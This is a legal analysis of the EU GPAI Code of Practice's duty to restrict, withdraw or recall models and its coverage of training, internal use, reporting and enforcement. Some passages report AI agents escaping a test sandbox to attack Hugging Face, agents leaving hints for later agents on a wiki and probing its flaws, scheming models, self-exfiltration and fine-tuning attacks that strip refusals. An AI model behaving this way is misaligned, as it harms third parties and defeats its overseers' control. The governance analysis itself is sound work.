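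Restricting who can use a model reduces the risk of loss of control much less than the risk of misuse. A model that might act against its operator's wishes may do so just as easily for a legitimate customer as for a criminal. To reduce this risk, the provider would have to restrict what the model can do, for example by denying it internet access or limiting how long it can work without supervision.

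Restricting a model through staged access can satisfy the first two of the three steps, because staged access is both a way of limiting supply and one of the Code's own examples of a safety mitigation. The company must still complete the third step by assessing the risk again with the restriction in place and determining that it is now acceptable. If 200 vetted firms can use the model safely, the company may supply those firms for as long as it wants, with no obligation to do anything more for the general public.

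The Code is less clear on whether the company may supply a restricted model while it carries out the new assessment. "Prior to proceeding" suggests that all supply has to stop until the assessment is finished. But if that were always so, the option to restrict a model instead of withdrawing it would serve no purpose.

The two can be reconciled if the restricted supply has to be acceptable from the start. If a risk will soon become unacceptable but isn't yet, the company can keep supplying the model while it acts, without breaking the opening sentence. If the risk is already unacceptable, the company needs good grounds to conclude at once that the restriction solves the problem. It may have them when, for instance, a dangerous ability depends on one tool, because the company can switch off that tool for everyone and quickly test whether the ability has gone. If it is only guessing, it should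 stop supplying the model until it knows.

### Withdrawal and recall

How far a provider can withdraw or recall a model depends on who has copies of it. An intermediate case between a hosted model and a public download is a model that the provider has given only to customers whose names it knows.

| Step | The provider hosts the model | Known customers hold copies | Anyone can download the model |
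|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Limit users, functions or amount of use | Change the contract and rely on customers to follow it | Change the licence, with little means of enforcing it |
| Withdraw | Switch off access | Stop delivering copies | Take down the download page, though copies may remain on other sites |
| Recall | Switch off access | Require customers to delete their copies, and check if the contract allows it | Ask users to delete their copies |

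Recalling a hosted model is technically easy but can be very disruptive, because other companies may have built products on it that would stop working immediately. Measure 4.2 has no rule about giving them notice. If the risk allows it, a provider could restrict the model and move customers to an older one before switching it off. Otherwise, customers will have to manage without that transition, which is a good reason for a hospital or a bank not to depend on a single model.

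When customers hold copies of a model, the provider's ability to have those copies deleted depends mainly on the contract. A provider that reserved the right to demand deletion before delivering the model is in a much better position than one that tries to negotiate it during an emergency. Customers also have to cooperate, and it is difficult to prove that someone has deleted every copy of a file.

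### Models that anyone can download

Once a provider has published a model's weights (another name for the main part of its parameters), all three steps become much weaker.

Recall is the most obvious problem. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, a recall only has to be a measure "aiming to achieve" its result, so a provider that takes down its page and asks everybody to delete the model might qualify even if nobody deletes it. But Measure 4.2 requires measures that "ensure" the risks are acceptable, which a request that most users ignore would not do.

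New mitigations don't help much once a model's parameters are public. The provider can quickly add a filter to the model on its own servers, but not to copies held by others. Security mitigations are no longer relevant, since Commitment 6 requires them only until the parameters are public. One of the few useful options left in Measure 5.1 is to give other people tools for reducing the risk. For example, if the model is good at finding software flaws, the provider could help the owners of vulnerable software find and fix those flaws before attackers exploit them.

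The new assessment will then probably fail too. The Code requires a signatory to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including widely used ones, so the downloaded copies would count. The company might never again be able to find the risk acceptable. It would have to keep its download page closed, even though this would do little to reduce the danger.

The rules on monitoring also fit downloaded models badly. The Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the provider retires the model from the market. A provider that takes down a dangerous model might therefore claim that it can stop monitoring while thousands of people are still using their copies. That claim would be hard to defend, because signatories must assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission says includes its use. But the definition would be better if it covered this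 case explicitly.

The Code does not forbid open release. One of Measure 5.1's examples of staged access is not publishing the parameters "initially", which implies that a provider may publish them later. But the provider must ensure that the risk will remain acceptable, and for a downloadable model that means for as long as copies exist.

The provider must also assume that some users will try to remove the safeguards. The Code requires safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to make it stop refusing dangerous requests, and it requires signatories to take their method of release into account. In the invented example, the provider could offer its model through an API because the safeguards counted as 96% effective. If it published the same model, attackers could train the refusals away, and filters on the provider's servers would not protect the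 downloaded copies. The model would almost certainly miss the 95% mark. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more promising safeguard for an open model, because an attacker can't switch it off and would have to train the model on the missing material.

The provider probably can't blame whoever removed the safeguards. Under the guidelines, another company usually becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Stopping a model from refusing requests normally takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission chose this threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This suggests that it should foresee the effects of small ones.

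It is therefore sensible for a provider to host a model for some time before publishing its weights. The provider can learn which dangerous uses people attempt and can still shut the model down if it has made a mistake. But hosting doesn't show how the model will behave once someone alters its weights, because users of the hosted model can't alter them. The provider would need to run its own fine-tuning attacks before publication and shouldn't treat a year without incidents on its API as proof that the weights would be safe to publish.

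### What "as necessary" means

The four market steps end with the words "as necessary", which a company could try to use to avoid the requirement in the opening sentence. It might say that it found the risk unacceptable but judged neither restriction nor withdrawal necessary, and so kept selling the model while its engineers worked on a fix.

A better reading is that "as necessary" lets the company choose among the steps. The sentence needs some such phrase because no model needs all four steps. A company can't recall a model it never released, and it doesn't need to withdraw one if a restriction is enough. The sentence is also meant to ensure that the risks are acceptable before the company proceeds, so a step is necessary if the company can't achieve this without it. The Code's rule that signatories must interpret every measure in light of its purpose also supports this reading.

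The company may sometimes be right that it doesn't need to stop or restrict supply. If it learns that a risk will become unacceptable in three weeks and installs a tested fix in one, it never supplies the model at an unacceptable level of risk. But if the risk is already unacceptable, the opening sentence prohibits continuing to supply the model unchanged. The company must stop or restrict supply until the fix is working, even if that takes only an afternoon.

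A strict regulator could therefore find a breach in every short delay between discovering a problem and solving it, while a lenient one could let "as necessary" cover weeks of repairs. The AI Office can settle this without changing the Code, since the European Commission notes that it may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with that guidance. A rule for these interim periods would help, perhaps one that allows less time the more serious the possible harm is.

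### Withholding a model only in the EU

A signatory that finds a model too risky might keep it out of the EU and sell it in the United States. This seems to comply with the market restrictions in Measure 4.2, because the Code adopts the Act's definitions, under which making a model available means supplying it on the EU market.

However, the opening sentence also covers "use", which the glossary of Samwald and colleagues defines as use by the signatory "or other actors". The definition has no geographical limit, so it includes American customers. On a literal reading, the signatory could not let anyone in the world use the model.

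That reading probably goes too far. The Code is meant to help companies show that they comply with the Act, and Article 2 (reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies) applies the Act's rules on models to providers that place them on the EU market. Article 2 also covers companies outside the EU when people use their output in the EU, but that clause mentions only AI systems, not models. The Code's timetable also supports a narrower reading, because the full risk assessment is due before the model enters the EU market. If a company never enters that market, the assessment never falls due, so it would be strange to find the company in breach for lacking one.

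A company that withholds a model from the EU must also exclude its use there in other companies' products. Suppose it sells the model to an American software firm, which builds a coding assistant and offers it in Germany. According to the European Commission, the model is now on the EU market, and the company that developed it is normally the provider. The software firm becomes the provider instead only if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in other companies' products.

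The software firm would have to comply with Article 55 for a model it didn't develop and may not understand well. If it hasn't signed the Code, it hasn't promised to follow Measure 4.2. The developer would have avoided the duty not to proceed, even though the model would be in use in Germany. These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

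Leaving the EU market is harder than never entering it. A provider that has already sold a model in the EU must deal with its existing customers, and may have to recall their copies as well as stop new sales. It has also been subject to Article 55 for that model. It is unclear whether its duties under the Code end when the last EU customer loses access, especially if the same model remains on sale everywhere else.

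The stronger objection to withholding a model only in the EU is that it does little to reduce the worst risks. A criminal in another country can use an American service to attack a European hospital, and a model that escapes human control elsewhere could still cause harm in the EU. Regional withholding works better against harms that depend on Europeans using the model, such as manipulation by a chatbot. One could therefore argue that regional withholding is not an "appropriate" measure for most systemic risks. This argument is convincing as policy but weaker as law, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models that the Act doesn't cover.

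CSET leaves open whether the Code will influence releases outside Europe. Providers may choose other ways of complying with the Act, which could limit the Code's effect. But training a model of this size costs so much that CSET thinks companies are unlikely to develop separate ones for different jurisdictions, which makes a global effect more likely. This argument is more persuasive for safeguards than for withholding. A company can withhold a model from Europe without training a second one, by blocking European customers and accepting the lost sales. If it wants to sell in the EU, it has to make its model safe enough to pass there, and once it has paid for that work it has little reason to sell a more dangerous version elsewhere.

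## Whether the duty covers training and internal use

Measure 4.2 seems to apply while a company trains a model and uses it internally, which can go on for months before the company sells it. The measure makes "the development" and "the use" of a model conditional on acceptable risk, and the glossary in Zacherl's copy of the Code counts use by the signatory itself. But the steps the measure lists for holding a model back, from keeping it off the market to recalling it, all concern supply to customers. None of them would interrupt a training run or stop the company's own researchers from using the model.

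Some of the worst risks don't depend on a release, so keeping a model off the market would not reduce them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI that companies use internally, describes how a company could lose control of its models by using them to automate AI research. If a model were scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), the company might unknowingly use it to build later models, or even to replace the safety researchers. The Code also includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models" in its description of loss of control.

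### What "development" and "use" can mean

One could read Measure 4.2 as a pre-release check that incidentally affects later development. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, comes close to this reading. It describes signatories as assessing risks before deployment, then using the result to decide whether to keep developing the model, sell it or use it.

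The Code's text supports reading the duty as covering training and internal use as well as market release. Measure 4.2 lists development and use separately from making a model available on the market, and the words "in particular" before its list of steps show that the list is not complete. Signatories must take whatever "appropriate measures" will make the risk acceptable, which could include pausing training or cutting off staff access. The Code's recitals also mention measures during development, before a model reaches the market. Its security appendix has detailed rules for protecting "unreleased model parameters", which would make little sense if the Code applied only from release.

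The duty can't be read so broadly that a company may not develop or use a model at all until it has found the risks acceptable. Before training starts there is no model to test, and afterwards the company has to use the model to test it. The company may also need to develop a dangerous model further to make the risks acceptable, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, and a ban on all development would prevent that.

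The sensible interpretation is that a company may always do the work needed to assess and reduce the risk, as long as it can do so safely. It needs a finding of acceptable risk for everything else, such as training the model to be more capable or giving it to 500 engineers as a coding assistant. The Code doesn't make this distinction explicitly, but Measure 4.2 is hard to apply without it.

### Checks during training

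Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment at least before the company places the model on the market, and again when certain conditions for updating its Model Report are met. Between full assessments and throughout training, the company runs what the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points it chooses.

The Code suggests defining trigger points by time, computing power used in training, stage of development, or who has access to the model. Trigger points can also depend on how much computing power the model uses when it answers, or on its affordances, meaning the tools and other opportunities it has to act. For example, a company might test its model each time the training computation doubles, and again before connecting it to the internet.

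These evaluations can be automatic and don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment, so the company doesn't need outside evaluators or state-of-the-art elicitation. Some leniency is reasonable, because ten checks would take most of a year if each took the 20 business days that the Code suggests for a full evaluation. But a quick test is more likely to underestimate a model's capabilities, especially if the model performs much better with expert prompting and good tools.

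The company must describe and justify its trigger points in its Framework. It must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before release. The Act presumes a model is in this class once its training passes a certain amount of computation, so the first deadline can fall during training.

The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points and no maximum gap between them. It doesn't specifically require a trigger point when staff start using the model for real work, although "user access" is among its examples. A company that left this one out would need to justify the omission, because a model that can edit the company's code can do much more harm than one that only answers test questions.

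### What would stop a training run

After a bad result at a trigger point, Measure 1.2 has the company broaden its assessment, or carry out a full one, "based on the results". The company decides at each stage, and training doesn't stop automatically. But if the company can't determine after that assessment that the risks are acceptable, Measure 4.2 prohibits it from proceeding with development.

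In the earlier invented example, the provider's cyber tier began when a model solved 50% of the tasks in a test suite, and the provider added 15 points to allow for under-elicitation. Suppose the provider trains a new model with 8 × 10^25 operations and tests it after each quarter of the run.

| Operations so far | Test score | Score with 15 points added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 20% | 35% |
| 4 × 10^25 | 31% | 46% |
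| 6 × 10^25 | 43% | 58% |

At the third test, the provider has to treat the model as having reached the tier, but the risk may still be acceptable. The model has no customers who could misuse it, so the main dangers are that somebody steals it or that it does something harmful on the provider's own computers. If the provider is well enough protected against both, it can reasonably continue.

If the provider's security isn't ready for a model at this tier, the provider should pause the run until it is. The Code lets companies introduce security measures in stages, but only in line with the model's growing capabilities. At the second test, the score had risen by 11 points in a quarter of the run, and another such rise would take the adjusted score to 57%. Measure 4.2 requires a company to act when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, so the provider should have started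 improving its security after that test, and might have avoided the pause. If it had tested only at the end of the run, it would have trained the model well past the tier without noticing.

A company is most likely to stop a training run because of weak security or signs that it may lose control of the model. The risk of misuse by customers will rarely be reason enough, because the company can deal with it before release. Outsiders would also find it difficult to tell that a company should have paused training, since the AI Office normally receives the Model Report only when the model is released.

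### Models that a company never releases

If the company never releases the model, it never has to complete the full pre-release assessment, and it is unclear whether the Act applies to the model at all. Kwon and Casper (2026), who compare how regulatory frameworks treat internal AI systems, list unclear scope as the first of three gaps. They consider the Code "decisive" for whether signatories' internal models face oversight.

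A signatory can promise more than the AI Act requires, but Measure 4.2 doesn't apply to an internal model that falls outside the Act's definition. This is because the Code's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's.

The case against covering internal models starts with Article 3 of the EU AI Act (2024). The Act's obligations fall on providers, and a model's provider is someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A company that keeps a model to itself doesn't supply it to anyone, so it doesn't place it on the market. The Act's separate term "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, but it applies only to AI systems. The legislators evidently knew how to regulate a company's own use but didn't do so for models.

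Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". The European Commission also says the Code is meant to make models "placed on the European market" safe and transparent. Because a breach can lead to large fines, a company can fairly expect the law to be clear about what it covers.

In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the EU AI Act. She considers this especially important for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems autonomously create new versions of themselves, because it often involves internal use.

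The best support for the view that the duty covers internal use is Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". It is hard to see why that sentence is there unless it removes the exemption for those models.

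The recital also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. A company can put a system into service for its own use, so a lab that turns its new model into an internal coding agent has arguably placed the model on the market, even if it sells nothing.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies and tests AI for dangerous behaviour, answers the argument from Article 2(8) by reading the exclusion for research and development as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that view, the exclusion ends when staff start using the model for ordinary work. But Apollo acknowledges that the position is uncertain for general-purpose models, because the provision on who the Act applies to mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service.

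The case for coverage has other weaknesses. A recital can help interpret a law, but it can't create an obligation that the articles don't contain. "Relevant obligations" could mean only those that apply once a model is on the market. The definition of putting into service also requires use in the EU, so the argument about the coding agent fails if the company uses it only in California. Recital 97 itself excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release.

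The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 resolve part of the dispute. According to the law firm Freshfields, they treat internal use as placing a model on the market when the use is essential to something the company supplies to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that checks every answer a public chatbot gives would presumably qualify. The case is less clear for a model that writes much of the chatbot's code, since the company could argue that its engineers could do the work without it, only more slowly.

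The guidelines also affect models that are still in training. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the obligations apply throughout a lifecycle that starts with the large pre-training run. This is difficult to reconcile with Article 2(8), and an early version of Apollo Research's summary said that training before deployment fell outside the Act altogether. The later version says only that activities such as experimentation and planning don't trigger the Act by themselves. One way to reconcile the guidelines with Article 2(8) is that the Act doesn't apply to a model that never gets past development, but a company that releases a model must be able to show that it managed the risks from the start.

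Many internal models are unreleased versions of a model that is already for sale, and they count as the same model if they come from the same large pre-training run. Whether the duty covers a signatory's internal model therefore probably depends on what kind of model it is.

| Internal model | Does the duty apply? | When is a full assessment due? |
|---|---|---|
| In training, for later release in the EU | Probably, from the large pre-training run | Before release at the latest |
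| Unreleased version of a model already on the EU market | Probably | When the version undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks |
| Separate model that is essential to a product or service in the EU | Yes, under the guidelines | Before the company starts using it that way |
| Separate model used only for research | Disputed, but probably not | No fixed time |

The last category may be fairly small at a commercial company, where successful research usually ends up in a product. But it could include the company's most capable model, when the company understands it least.

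The Commission doesn't seem to have settled the matter since Andrš's article appeared. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (October 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had defended the Act, saying it can keep up with new developments because its rules cover the lifecycle of models. She also mentioned guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take. Her remarks fit the view that the Act covers training, but they leave open whether it covers a model that never reaches the market.

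### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web called the incident the first documented case of an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking another company's live systems.

Soares reported that the agent ran on two OpenAI models. The news report *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Although the victim was another company, none of the market steps in Measure 4.2 would have prevented the attack, because the model with the broadest confirmed role wasn't on the market.

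If the Code covered the research model before the test, OpenAI could use the model only in ways whose risks it had found acceptable. This rule can't have prohibited the test itself, since the Code requires companies to measure what their models, including versions with few or no safeguards, can do in a cyberattack. But OpenAI would have needed good reasons to believe that the test environment could contain a model this capable. OpenAI could also have defined a change in the model's tools or network access as a trigger point for a lighter evaluation, which would have been an obvious choice.

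The Code's security appendix lists sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. It doesn't mention stopping a model from attacking somebody else, although a good sandbox should do both. The escape shows that the isolation failed, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code, because an appropriate precaution can still fail. To judge whether OpenAI broke it, one would need to know how the company had tested the environment and what it expected the models to do.

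If the Code didn't cover the research model, Measure 4.2 required nothing for it before the test. The duty would still have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, including OpenAI's internal use of it, if that model was on the EU market.

The requirements after the breach are clearer, at least for Sol. The Code gives a serious incident involving a model as an example of a reason to update the Model Report, which also requires repeating the full assessment. OpenAI would have had to do this within a "reasonable" time. If it could no longer find Sol's risks acceptable, it would have had to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. An incident involving a similar model can have the same effect, so the research model's behaviour could also have reopened the assessment of OpenAI's other products.

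OpenAI would probably have had to review its Framework too. The Code requires a review before the next annual one if a serious incident is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. The review has to consider whether the company's procedures are adequate and whether it has followed them, which in this case should include its procedures for running dangerous tests.

The research model may have had no Model Report to update, in which case no full assessment was due. If the Code covered the model, OpenAI had to take the incident into account in its continuous assessment and, unless it could find the risks acceptable, stop using the model for anything except safety work. But the Code set no deadline for deciding whether the risks were acceptable. The rules were therefore least definite for the model that played the largest part in the breach, unless it came from the same pre-training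 run as a model already on the EU market.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had its own incidents, had both informed the Commission before the public found out. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this breach but may not require companies to report future ones. Reporting also comes too late to prevent the harm.

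The AI Office could help by issuing guidance that makes the start of internal use a trigger point, with a full assessment for any model clearly more capable than the company's released ones. This would work for models the Act covers, but the EU would probably have to change the Act to cover models used purely for research.

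## How the decision is documented and reopened

A company that decides to proceed with a model has to explain the decision to the AI Office in its Model Report. According to Zacherl's copy of the Code, Measure 7.2 requires the report to include:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold; and
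- a description of how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders such as governments informed it, and whether and how independent evaluators did.

The second item is probably the most useful, because the provider has to write down in advance what would undermine its reasoning. In the earlier invented example, the provider could have written that its justification would no longer hold if its safeguards against cyber misuse blocked fewer than 95% of attempts in a weekly test. When users found a trick that cut the figure to 88%, the justification would clearly have failed. But the Code doesn't require measurable conditions, so the provider could instead have written "if our safeguards become much less effective" and then argued about whether 88% was low enough.

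OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows what a condition for reopening the decision might look like. As Martino Lena describes, OpenAI's system card reports that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard, but said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A further loss would be an obvious condition to list in a Model Report.

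The rest of the Model Report contains the evidence. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the AI Office see, for example, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test software crashed. The company must also include any available reports from its outside evaluators and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

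Even with this much evidence, the AI Office may struggle to compare providers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk.

The AI Office has started to say which justifications it will accept. In July 2026 it met the Signatory Taskforce, a group that helps companies apply the Code consistently. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office said companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules on evidence and procedure. A company that justifies a release by how little its model adds to existing risks will therefore need an unusually well-documented case.

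### When the AI Office receives the documents

The company must confirm its Framework, by obtaining the approvals its own governance rules require, at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework. It must also give the Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact the report only where national security law requires.

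A company may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes the model makes to the wider risk landscape. The extra time is only for delivering the report, not for finishing the risk assessment.

Suppose a company with a new Framework releases a model on Monday, 1 February 2027, and uses all the time the Code allows. It confirms the Framework on 18 January and sends it to the AI Office on 25 January. The AI Office receives the interim report on release day and the full test results on 22 February, three weeks after customers got the model.

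The good-faith condition gives the AI Office some influence, since a company it distrusts has to deliver the full report by release day. The Code doesn't say how a company finds out whether the AI Office trusts it, so a prudent company would ask before delaying its full report.

### What reopens a decision

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples are:

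- one of the conditions the company listed has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers;
- the ways people use the model or build it into products have changed or will change materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred, involving this model or a similar one; and
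- other developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Because an update involves another full risk assessment, giving a chatbot control of users' computers could reopen the decision even if nothing has gone wrong.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the update before making the change available on the market. For events the company didn't choose, the Code says only that the company "should" complete the update within a reasonable time of learning about them.

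Measure 4.2 still applies while the company writes the update. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company must restrict or withdraw the model unless it has a new reason to consider the risk acceptable. A better test from a university is a weaker reason to restrict or withdraw the model, because it shows only that the company should check its old result.

The company must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this update if:

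- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report;
- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

The second exception depends on a prediction, and the Code doesn't specify what happens if the new model is late. The six-month rule may not matter much for the leading companies, since they often release a stronger model before the update is due. The older model may then no longer be among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it. In that case, the company would reopen its decision only if somebody noticed a problem.

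Signatories must monitor their models after release, for instance by collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, or analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office said at the July meeting that data on how people use a model can inform several stages of the risk assessment.

Outside evaluators can also find grounds for reopening a decision. The company must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

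### Serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, the deadline for the initial report depends on the harm.

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
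| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or self-exfiltration of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a security breach, probably because a breach can still spread, while it may take time to establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

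The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. A company must also report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof. In these cases, it makes sense to count from the day the suspicion became reasonable.

The initial report covers the basic facts, including the dates, victims, chain of events and company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal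 is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

A near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, has no reporting deadline. It can still reopen the decision to proceed, and the AI Office may then first learn of it from an updated Model Report. If the company decides the near miss didn't undermine its justification, the AI Office may never hear of it.

Two cases from 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a company has met its reporting duties. In the first, four security experts found that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German collaborative website for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents between 11 May and 2 July. Some agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. The experts counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

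ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had received it. Judging whether the report was on time would require that date, the date OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement, and a view on which kind of harm this was.

In the second case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a security incident called "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but it also notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. If RubyGems was severe enough, informal contact wasn't sufficient,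 because the Code requires a report with specified contents.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Measure 8.1 requires each signatory to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The Code presumes that a company has complied if it assigns them, as appropriate for its risks, in roughly this way:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
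- The executives in charge of activities such as research or product development own the risks, which means they manage them and the response to serious incidents.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run the business activities that create the risk.
- A head of internal audit or someone similar gives the board assurance that the company's processes are adequate.

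A head of product who is responsible for risk can order changes to the product, but usually also wants to release it. The risk officer is supposed to counterbalance the head of product, but the Code doesn't give them a veto. None of the four responsibilities explicitly includes the decision to proceed, so the company chooses who makes it and then describes the process in the Model Report. A good description would include any objections from the risk officer, though the Code doesn't specifically require this.

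The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it considers that measure most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, taking into account proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It also gives providers a detailed checklist based on best practices from other safety-critical industries.

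Appointing a risk officer but not letting them see the test results should count against a company when the measure is interpreted by its purpose. Measure 8.2 supports this because it requires the company to give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information.

### What the documents leave out

The AI Office doesn't have to approve a release, so a model is normally already on the market by the time the Office finds the provider's justification weak. The Office can then demand more information. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

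The Model Report mainly documents decisions to go ahead. No report is due if a company finds a new model too dangerous and never releases it, or if it only ever intended to use the model internally. The AI Office might therefore know least about the cases where the duty not to proceed had the greatest effect.

The AI Office may still learn something about internal models indirectly. In its report on a released model, a company must outline how it plans to use other AI models to develop that model further, which could reveal a powerful internal one. Signatories must also record the key decisions in their risk management and show the AI Office the records on request. But they don't have to keep the records in one place, and the AI Office needs some reason to ask for them.

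An employee could give it that reason. Measure 8.3 of the Code lists several signs of a healthy risk culture as examples, and one is not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities. Because this is only an example, employees would have to rely mainly on whistleblower law for protection.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

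If a company publishes a summary of a Model Report, it must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to publish the conditions under which its justification would fail. Without those conditions, a researcher who discovers a new way around the safeguards can't tell whether the company has promised to treat that as a reason to reconsider.

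## What the European Commission can enforce

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory promises to restrict, withdraw or recall its own model if it can't find the risks acceptable by its own criteria. The Commission can request the same three steps under Article 93 of the AI Act, whether or not the company has signed the Code. It can do so even if the company has followed Measure 4.2 and found the risks acceptable.

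In other ways the promise goes further than the Commission's power. It mentions development as well as sales, and it applies without the Commission first having to notice a problem, gather evidence and decide to act.

### Whether a broken promise can lead to a fine

The Commission can't fine a company simply for breaking Measure 4.2. Article 101 of the Act allows it to fine a model provider on four grounds:

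- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93; and
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Breaking the Code isn't on this list, so the Commission would have to show that the company had also infringed Article 55.

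The broken promise would still be strong evidence of a breach. In the earlier hypothetical, the provider accepted the cyber risk only if its safeguards blocked at least 95% of attempts, but they later blocked only 88%. If the provider kept selling the model unchanged, it could hardly claim to have mitigated the risk adequately, since its own Framework classed that risk as unacceptable. According to Mondaq, the Commission must also establish that a breach was intentional or negligent. A provider that ignores its own written threshold is at least negligent.

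If another provider had set its threshold at 80%, the same 88% would count as a pass, and the Commission would have to prove from scratch that the safeguards were inadequate. A company that sets a stricter threshold therefore gives the Commission better evidence against itself, which creates an incentive to set a lenient one. The Code's requirement that criteria be appropriate limits how lenient a threshold can be, but doesn't remove the incentive.

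A misleading Model Report is a similar problem. Article 101 probably doesn't treat false statements in it as a separate offence, because the company delivers the report under the Code and not in reply to a formal request. The Commission can get around this by formally requesting the same information.

### From dialogue to evaluation

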